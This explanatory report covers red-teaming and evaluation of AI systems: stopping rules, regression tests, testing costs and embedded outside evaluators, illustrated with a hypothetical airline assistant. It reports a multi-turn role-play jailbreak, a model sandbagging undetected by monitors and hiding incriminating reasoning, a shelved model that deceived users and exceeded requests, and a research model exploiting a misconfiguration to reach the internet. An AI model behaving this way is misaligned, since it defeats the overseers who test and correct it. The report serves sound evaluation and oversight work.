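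Microsoft repeated the cycle "multiple times", but the paper gives neither the number of rounds nor a rule for stopping. Phi-3's successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, resisted well-known jailbreaks when the red team tested it in four languages. However, a role play spread over several messages got it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four.

### Regression tests for GPT-6 Astra

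OpenAI ran regression tests on GPT-6 Astra using jailbreaks from previous testing periods, then ran new attacks with its latest automated attackers. It needed the regression tests because a new model can become vulnerable again to an old jailbreak, and the new attacks because a model that resists every old jailbreak may have learned to recognise only those.

OpenAI warns that Astra's scores generally aren't comparable with those in earlier system cards, as with its harassment forecasts. The comparison figures for older models may also come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first released. Less than three weeks after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI corrected Astra's own results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had set up the test incorrectly. To keep its own results comparable, the airline should store the model version, instructions, judge and test set with every result,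 and rerun the old assistant whenever any part of the test changes.

Rerunning old failures, such as past jailbreaks, also can't show that a safeguard has become weaker. OpenAI found Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it kept more closely to what its developers intended, but harder to monitor. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. Anyone who relies on a monitor or filter has to test it again with each new model, even if the monitor or filter hasn't changed.

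### Test sets that grow with the instructions

Small teams rarely train models. They mostly edit instructions, which takes seconds, but testing an edit properly takes days. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners who were building products such as banking chatbots. One had spent two months adjusting instructions until "at some point we just had to settle". In another team, three developers typed in roughly 100 queries over an hour or two and kept the instructions if the results looked good. At the airline's assumed traffic, 100 conversations without a failure would still be consistent with 12,000 failures a month. Another practitioner could get representatives to review outputs only about once a month.

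Lee and Kahng built a tool that adds test cases as a developer revises the instructions. A model suggests messages that the current instructions may handle badly. When the developer marks a reply as wrong and records why, the tool generates three similar messages to check for the same fault. After the developer revises the instructions, the tool reruns every stored case and shows the old and new replies side by side.

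In a trial, 16 people recruited through university mailing lists wrote rules for moderating online comments, once with the tool and once with a plain editor, for up to ten minutes each time. They collected an average of 14.2 test cases with the tool and 7.9 without it. The instructions they wrote with the tool also agreed better with their own judgements of 20 comments kept out of the exercise. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed violations and false alarms, was 0.69 with the tool and 0.56 without it. The tool also suggested new wording for the instructions, so the larger test set may not explain all of the improvement, and ten minutes of moderation is very different from running a customer service. But the airline could easily copy the habit by keeping a spreadsheet with each failure, the reason it was wrong, three variations and one similar request that the assistant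 should grant.

### Stopping rules

A round of testing can't show that the next one would find no problems, so the team needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest rule is a fixed budget, such as four rounds or six weeks. Managers can plan around it, but it doesn't depend on how well the assistant works. Engineers may also keep making fixes until the last day, leaving the airline to release a version nobody has tested. The budget should therefore reserve a final round for testing a version that won't be changed before release.

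Another rule is to stop when new findings become rare. If four rounds turn up 30, 14, 6 and 2 new faults, the assistant may be nearly finished, or the testers may have run out of ideas. Lee and Kahng simulated eight cycles of finding failures and revising instructions. Accuracy rose from 40.8% to 51.7% in the first cycle, then more slowly to a peak of 59.1% in the seventh, and fell to 58.8% in the eighth. A team that stopped when progress levelled off would have released a system that was wrong about four times in ten. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round.

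The airline can test whether its people have run out of ideas by having two teams look for faults separately. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second team found half of the faults the first team found, so its 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 30. Together the teams have found 25 different faults, so about five remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from the share of marked animals they catch again. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, but both teams will find the obvious ones, so the number left is probably higher than the estimate.

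The strictest rule is to set a maximum failure rate in advance. The airline might decide to release the assistant only after 30,000 test conversations without a false refund promise, which would show with 95% confidence that it will make no more than about 40 such promises a month. This works for one attempt. But if the true rate is exactly at the limit, each attempt has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a team that makes ten useless fixes and tests after each one has a 40% chance of passing at least once. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each of the ten attempts would need about 53,000 conversations without a false promise. Each attempt also needs new conversations, or the engineers will end up fixing only the ones in the test.

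The airline should judge common faults by their failure rate and the worst faults by the list of findings that block a release. The budget determines when managers must decide, but running out of money should never count as a pass. Instead of launching or postponing the whole system, they can launch part of it. An assistant that answers questions about fares but can't pay refunds needs far less evidence, so the airline could launch that while it tests the rest.

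### Shortened and delayed releases

Competition puts pressure on developers to shorten testing, whatever stopping rule they have set. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its latest models from months to days. OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which was about to be released.

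OpenAI's explanation was that testing had become more efficient. That month, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* described a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, with experts still making "deep dives" to check that the tests measured the right things. Automation saves time on tests that already exist, but it helps less with the kind of discovery the GPT-4 tester described, which depends on people trying things for weeks.

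The same update said OpenAI might "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, the company won't release a model with dangerous capabilities until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, a standard that is easier to relax under pressure than a numerical one. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

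Outside testers have since had more time than the Financial Times described, though still far less than they had with GPT-4. The private firms that tested GPT-5.6 had more than a month, and SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The clearest sign of change is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. It had launched GPT-6 Astra that month, and two further models, Sol and Luna, followed later in the month, a pace that Gangwar (2026) called breakneck in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that GPT-6.1 Astra had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for without checking back with them, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t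 Quite Meet the Bar'*.

In November, OpenAI wrote that it had held back models, including this one, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It acknowledged that requiring stronger evidence slows releases, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out that month. So tests can stop a release even at a company under strong competitive pressure, which the release of GPT-5.6 had left in doubt. Outsiders still can't tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was or how far the model fell short.

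OpenAI also paused work on its most capable models twice in 2026 over concerns about whether it could contain them during that work. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in some training, during which the company strengthened its closed research environments and extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The second pause was under way when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but that was a separate decision about whether the model behaved well enough to release. Containment problems can still delay safety tests, because researchers run them in the same environments, so OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

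### A minimum testing period

A law could reduce the competitive pressure to release early by requiring, say, 60 days between giving testers the final version and releasing it. Every developer would face the same delay, so none would fall behind its competitors by being careful. The GPT-4 tester's experience also suggests that some discoveries take weeks, however many computers a company uses.

The main difficulty is deciding when the 60 days begin. If every fix restarts them, four fixes would take 240 days, and developers would have a reason to leave small faults unfixed. If fixes don't restart them, a developer could submit an early version, change it heavily and release something the testers never saw. The 60 days also don't guarantee much work, since a company could leave the model untouched for most of them.

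Waiting can also leave users with a worse model. GPT-6 Astra resisted prompt injections much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a two-month delay would have kept people on the more vulnerable model longer. At the airline's assumed traffic, a 60-day delay would send about 800,000 more conversations to its human staff. If the rule covered every edit to the instructions, the airline couldn't quickly correct a wrong fare.

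A minimum period makes most sense for outside testers' access to major new models, where a missed danger could do the most harm and the developer has the strongest reason to hurry. Fixes during the period shouldn't restart it if the developer reruns the regression tests and gives the testers the changed version, as OpenAI did with SecureBio. The law should exempt urgent security fixes, and it should leave products like the airline's to the stopping rules above.

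### Whether testing comes too late

Majumdar and colleagues make the more basic objection that testing something already built misses the point of red teaming, which was meant to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out. They divide a system's life into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and want critics involved in each. In the first stage, critics would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do.

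In the airline's case, somebody should have asked at that stage whether the assistant needs to pay refunds without staff approval. Deciding that it doesn't would have taken one meeting and made much of the fraud testing unnecessary. After months of development, with a launch date announced, the same answer would mean rebuilding the product, and the managers would be much less willing to accept that answer.

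For developers of the largest models, the objection is stronger, because a model can do damage before its release, as happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI has accepted much of the argument. It now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and in August it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered such evidence from smaller runs. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it for coding, and OpenAI restricted its use at first. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier run before continuing it. OpenAI says it aspires to a full safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument used in aviation.

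Outsiders are also getting involved earlier. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine models during training and internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. The testing organisation METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

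Early checks can't replace the late ones, though. The false refund promise might have come from a combination of an outdated page, a vague instruction and the model's tendencies, which nobody could have seen before the engineers assembled the system. Majumdar and colleagues accept that testing before release will never find every problem, and they want monitoring to continue afterwards. For the airline, that means adding each customer-reported failure to the regression tests for the next version.

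## What the testing costs and who can pay for it

Each round of testing and fixing adds to the airline's bill, which comes to roughly:

total cost = set-up + rounds × (runs × price per run + attack hours × wage + review hours × wage) + cost of delay

The airline pays once for set-up, which includes building the copy of the booking database and the simulated payment system. A run is one simulated conversation, and its price includes the automated judge and the model that plays the customer. The formula covers only the search for faults. Repairs also take engineers' time, but nobody can estimate how much until the testers have found faults.

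### The airline's budget

All the quantities and prices in this table are assumptions, in US dollars:

| Item | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, once | 200 engineering hours | $80 | $16,000 |
| Simulated conversations, each round | 30,000 | $0.10 | $3,000 |
| Attack hours, each round | 200 | $80 | $16,000 |
| Review hours, each round | 133 | $60 | $7,980 |
| One round | | | $26,980 |
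| Three rounds with set-up | | | $96,940 |

The 200 attack hours are an average of 240 in the first round, as in the two-week plan for four testers, and 180 in each of the next two. The review hours are enough to read every conversation the judge flags and a random 1,000 of those it passes.

Three rounds with set-up therefore cost about $97,000 before any delay. About nine-tenths of this is labour, and the attackers' wages alone make up half. Computing costs only $9,000, so running fewer conversations would save very little. Experts could raise the labour bill further. If a doctor who charges $200 an hour replaced a regular reviewer for 20 hours in each round, each round would cost $2,800 more.

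Doubling the number of rounds to six raises the total to about $178,000. Keeping three rounds but running ten times as many conversations in each would raise it to about $231,000. The extra computing would cost $81,000, about as much as three more rounds, and someone would also have to read ten times as many conversations flagged by the judge.

Extra rounds give the engineers more chances to repair the assistant, while extra conversations let them measure its failure rate more precisely. If 300,000 conversations produced no failures, the upper bound would fall from 40 failures a month to four. That precision is wasted while the assistant still fails often, so the airline could save the large sample for the last round, when the version won't change any more, and pay about $142,000 in total.

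The $0.10 price is the least certain assumption. On τ-bench, one airline task has cost between less than a cent and $3.60, depending on the agent. At $3.60 a conversation, the airline's three rounds would cost about $412,000, almost four-fifths of it for computing. The airline should therefore measure the price on a few hundred conversations before deciding how many to run.

### The cost of delay

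Suppose a conversation costs the airline $2 more when a person handles it than when the assistant does. At 400,000 conversations a month, each month of delay then costs $800,000, about eight times the whole testing budget.

On these figures, the airline should pay to finish sooner. Eight attackers working for one week earn about as much in total as four working for two, and if they bring the launch forward by a week, the airline gains about $185,000. It can also test some parts while the engineers are still building others, so that less of the testing delays the launch. Launching the fare questions first and the refunds later reduces the cost further.

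Managers want to stop testing early because, by the same arithmetic, another week seems to cost them more than the wages and computing for six full rounds. But the $800,000 saving assumes that the assistant works. The airline loses part of it if the assistant makes false promises or leaks itineraries, and it needs the tests to find out whether the assistant does either.

### What a frontier developer spends

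Computing is a much larger expense for a company that trains leading models. OpenAI put its search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 at more than 700,000 A100-equivalent hours. In April 2026, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* used hourly rates of $2.50 for Nvidia's H100, which is faster than the A100, and $1.50 for the A10, which is slower. An A100 presumably costs between the two, so the search would have cost between $1.05 million and $1.75 million. If OpenAI used H100s, which at peak speed can do about three times the work of A100s, it would have cost closer to $600,000.

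Even the lowest of these estimates is six times the airline's budget, and it covers only one kind of attack. For the company, though, even the highest estimate is small. The article puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million, and the highest estimate for the jailbreak search is 3.5% of $50 million.

The labour is harder to price because developers publish little about it. At the airline's assumed wage, a month of the outside firms' work on GPT-5.6 would have cost about $51,000 with four testers and about $1.3 million with a hundred. Human testing may therefore have been a minor expense, or it may have cost as much as the automated search. Anthropic's bug bounty on Fable 5 took an estimated 1,000 hours, which would be worth $80,000 at the same wage, though bounty participants usually earn a reward only if they find something.

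### What published tests cost

Prices are easier to find for benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents with common software and records the expense, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs. They covered nine models on nine benchmarks, at an average of $1.84 per run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* lists what one evaluation costs on some well-known tests:

| Benchmark | What the evaluation involves | Cost |
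|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent fixes 50 software bugs | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent answers questions that require tools such as web search | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | One pass through seven research-engineering tasks | $140 to $840 |
| The Well | Training one new model design on 16 scientific datasets | About $2,400 |
| MLE-bench | One agent enters 75 data-science competitions | About $5,500 |
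| PaperBench | One agent reproduces 20 machine-learning papers from scratch | About $9,500 |

The ranges are wide because the price depends on the model, the software around it and how long the agent is allowed to work. Among the models on the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better result. On a benchmark of web tasks, one agent completed 40% for $1,577 and another completed 42% for $171.

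Grading can also cost more than the work it grades. In PaperBench, the agent's model calls cost about $8,000, and grading the results with the o1 model would cost about $16,600. A smaller model grades them for $1,320 instead. Because many groups couldn't afford the full benchmark, OpenAI made a version that costs about $4,200. This version grades the agent's code without running it, so it can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

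These prices are for a single run. Agents' results vary from run to run, so a reliable comparison needs repeats. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, and evaluating one agent on PaperBench eight times would cost $76,000.

Human baselines, which show how well people do on the same tasks, add a large labour cost. For RE-Bench, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. At the airline's assumed $80 an hour, the maximum of 568 hours would cost about $45,000, more than 50 times as much as the most expensive machine pass in the table. Machine learning specialists would probably charge more. But researchers can reuse a human baseline for every later model, while they have to pay for new machine runs each time.

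### Why some tests shrink and others don't

Developers can make fixed question sets much cheaper to run. Stanford University's HELM benchmark cost roughly $100,000 in 2022 for 30 models in 42 settings. Researchers later found that they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order, which would lower the cost to between $500 and $1,000. This works because most questions don't help to separate the models. If strong and weak models both answer a question correctly, removing it doesn't change the order.

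Agent tests can be shortened by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. They start with far fewer tasks, and each task can take dozens of model calls, so even a short list is expensive. Their results are also noisier, and removing tasks increases the effect of chance. The best available method keeps the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, because these separate the agents best. It would cut the $320,000 cost of the repeated runs to $91,000 at best. Tests in which somebody has to train a model, such as The Well, can hardly be shortened. The Well requires 80 training runs, each of which takes 12 hours on one chip.

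All these savings preserve the ranking of models, but for a release the airline needs a limit on how often its system fails. Cutting its 30,000 conversations by a factor of 3.5 would save about $3,500 a round in computing and reading. However, finding no failures in the smaller test would be consistent with as many as 140 failures a month, instead of 40.

The airline can still use the idea earlier, when it chooses a supplier. The researchers who shortened HELM also designed a procedure that gives every model a cheap test and only the best candidates an expensive one. The airline could similarly try five models on a few hundred conversations each, then run the full 30,000 only on the best one.

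Sharing results saves money on any kind of test. At present, a developer may pay to run a benchmark, a university pays to reproduce part of it, and an auditor and a journalist pay again to test the same models. Each usually publishes only a score, which nobody else can build on. If four groups each run PaperBench on one agent, they spend $38,000 in total. If the first group publishes the complete record of its run and grading, the other three can spend their combined $28,500 on new variations of the tasks. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, has made a common format for these records, along with tools that convert existing logs to it.

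According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, using each expensive result twice would save more than all the shortening methods combined. That is plausible for tests like The Well, but for agent tests, using a result twice only halves the cost, which shortening can already do. Combining the two could cut the cost per user by a factor of seven. Sharing also has risks, because published tasks can end up in training data, and an outsider who relies on a developer's own records isn't checking them independently.

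### Who can afford to check a developer

Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost a university group about $171,000. A single GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. Money now tends to limit what academics, government institutes and journalists can test before technical ability does, so reliable results on the most expensive tests increasingly come from the companies that build the models.

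Government institutes can spend more than most universities, but their tests are also more demanding. The UK AI Security Institute has given agents up to 50 million tokens for a hacking task. At Claude Opus 4.1's list price, an attempt that used them all would cost at least $750, and a hundred such attempts at least $75,000, before any discount for text the model has already processed.

Nonprofit evaluators depend mostly on donors. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $600,000 for computing in July 2026 and $22.7 million in general support that October, both from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The $600,000 would pay for about 63 PaperBench evaluations, or almost two full sets of repeated runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It is also close to the lowest cost estimate for OpenAI's jailbreak search on one family of models.

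METR, another nonprofit evaluator, had an operating budget of $8.2 million and revenue of $13.6 million in 2025, according to Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors, the UK AI Security Institute and, in small part, a contract with the European AI Office. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free model access.

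Staff are the main constraint on METR's work. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder writes that fundraising limits hiring to some degree, especially because pay at AI companies has risen so fast. She also describes free access to developers' models as a conflict of interest, because an evaluator that annoyed a developer could lose that access and might not be able to afford the same work at list prices.

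### Evaluators inside the companies

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. The companies supply the computing, so these evaluators don't need a developer's budget, and they can examine things that testers outside the company couldn't pay to see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on procedures that a tester who receives only the finished model can't check, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use a model.

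Anthropic announced its programme on 15 October, after signing a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and should neither hold shares in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

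The fullest account of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic, other than Anthropic's own, is the Ukrainian-language *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR's team has roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories such as customer data and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

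OpenAI's arrangements, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are separate agreements with four organisations. The terms that Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out are narrower than METR's at Anthropic, and Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The table compares three of the arrangements:

| Evaluator | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
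|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools, and staff who may speak as they would to colleagues | Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and pre-approved staff | No use of staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently |
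| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected safety tests | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The restriction on Transluce matters because early problems would appear in internal models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its graders, it could tell OpenAI, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the unredacted findings, but the public would not. Transluce will at least report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right, which Apollo considers essential, to explain the limits of its work.

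Other researchers think OpenAI's programme is too restricted. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews with employees show evaluators what they are missing. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with that employee. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

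An employee who has noticed something worrying will probably hesitate to speak if the company learns about the conversation first. NPR also reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, including the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. The dismissals are unlikely to encourage other employees to speak, whatever the reasons for them.

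### What the first inside assessment shows

METR published its first large assessment from inside Anthropic on 5 November. It estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews. That is about 1,100 hours, assuming a 40-hour week. At the airline's $80 an hour, the labour would cost $88,000, though METR's researchers could presumably earn much more at the companies they assess. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free tokens.

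In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

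The reason is plausible, but readers can't check whether the missing evidence supports 1.3 or 3, so they have to trust METR's judgement. For this assessment, Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information, which is much broader than the narrow categories it announced in October. However, METR could state its main conclusions freely and put the disclosure about the removals at the top, which an evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do.

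*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time for the company to respond and fix problems before the assessors publish. This delay is reasonable for a jailbreak that anybody could copy, but it mainly protects the company when the finding is that OpenAI ignored a warning, because there is nothing to patch.

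### Independence and authority

Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would normally have to stay away from its audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the task.

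Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that political critics also attack some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A shared worldview can influence which risks an evaluator looks for, though it doesn't make a particular measurement wrong. Repeatable tests help because sceptics can rerun them.

Commercial ties may matter more. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The work may well make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an independent check.

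Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Anthropic compares its programme to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. METR can publish criticism and leave, but it can't demand a document or stop a release. A larger budget would let METR hire more people but wouldn't give it more authority, and only a law could give evaluators a right to stay.

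A law could also require developers to pay into a common fund, which a public body would use to hire evaluators and assign them to companies. Then no developer could choose its own evaluator or reward a lenient one. OpenAI may have spent about $1 million on computing to search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. If ten developers each paid that much every year, the fund would receive $10 million a year, more than METR's operating budget of $8.2 million.
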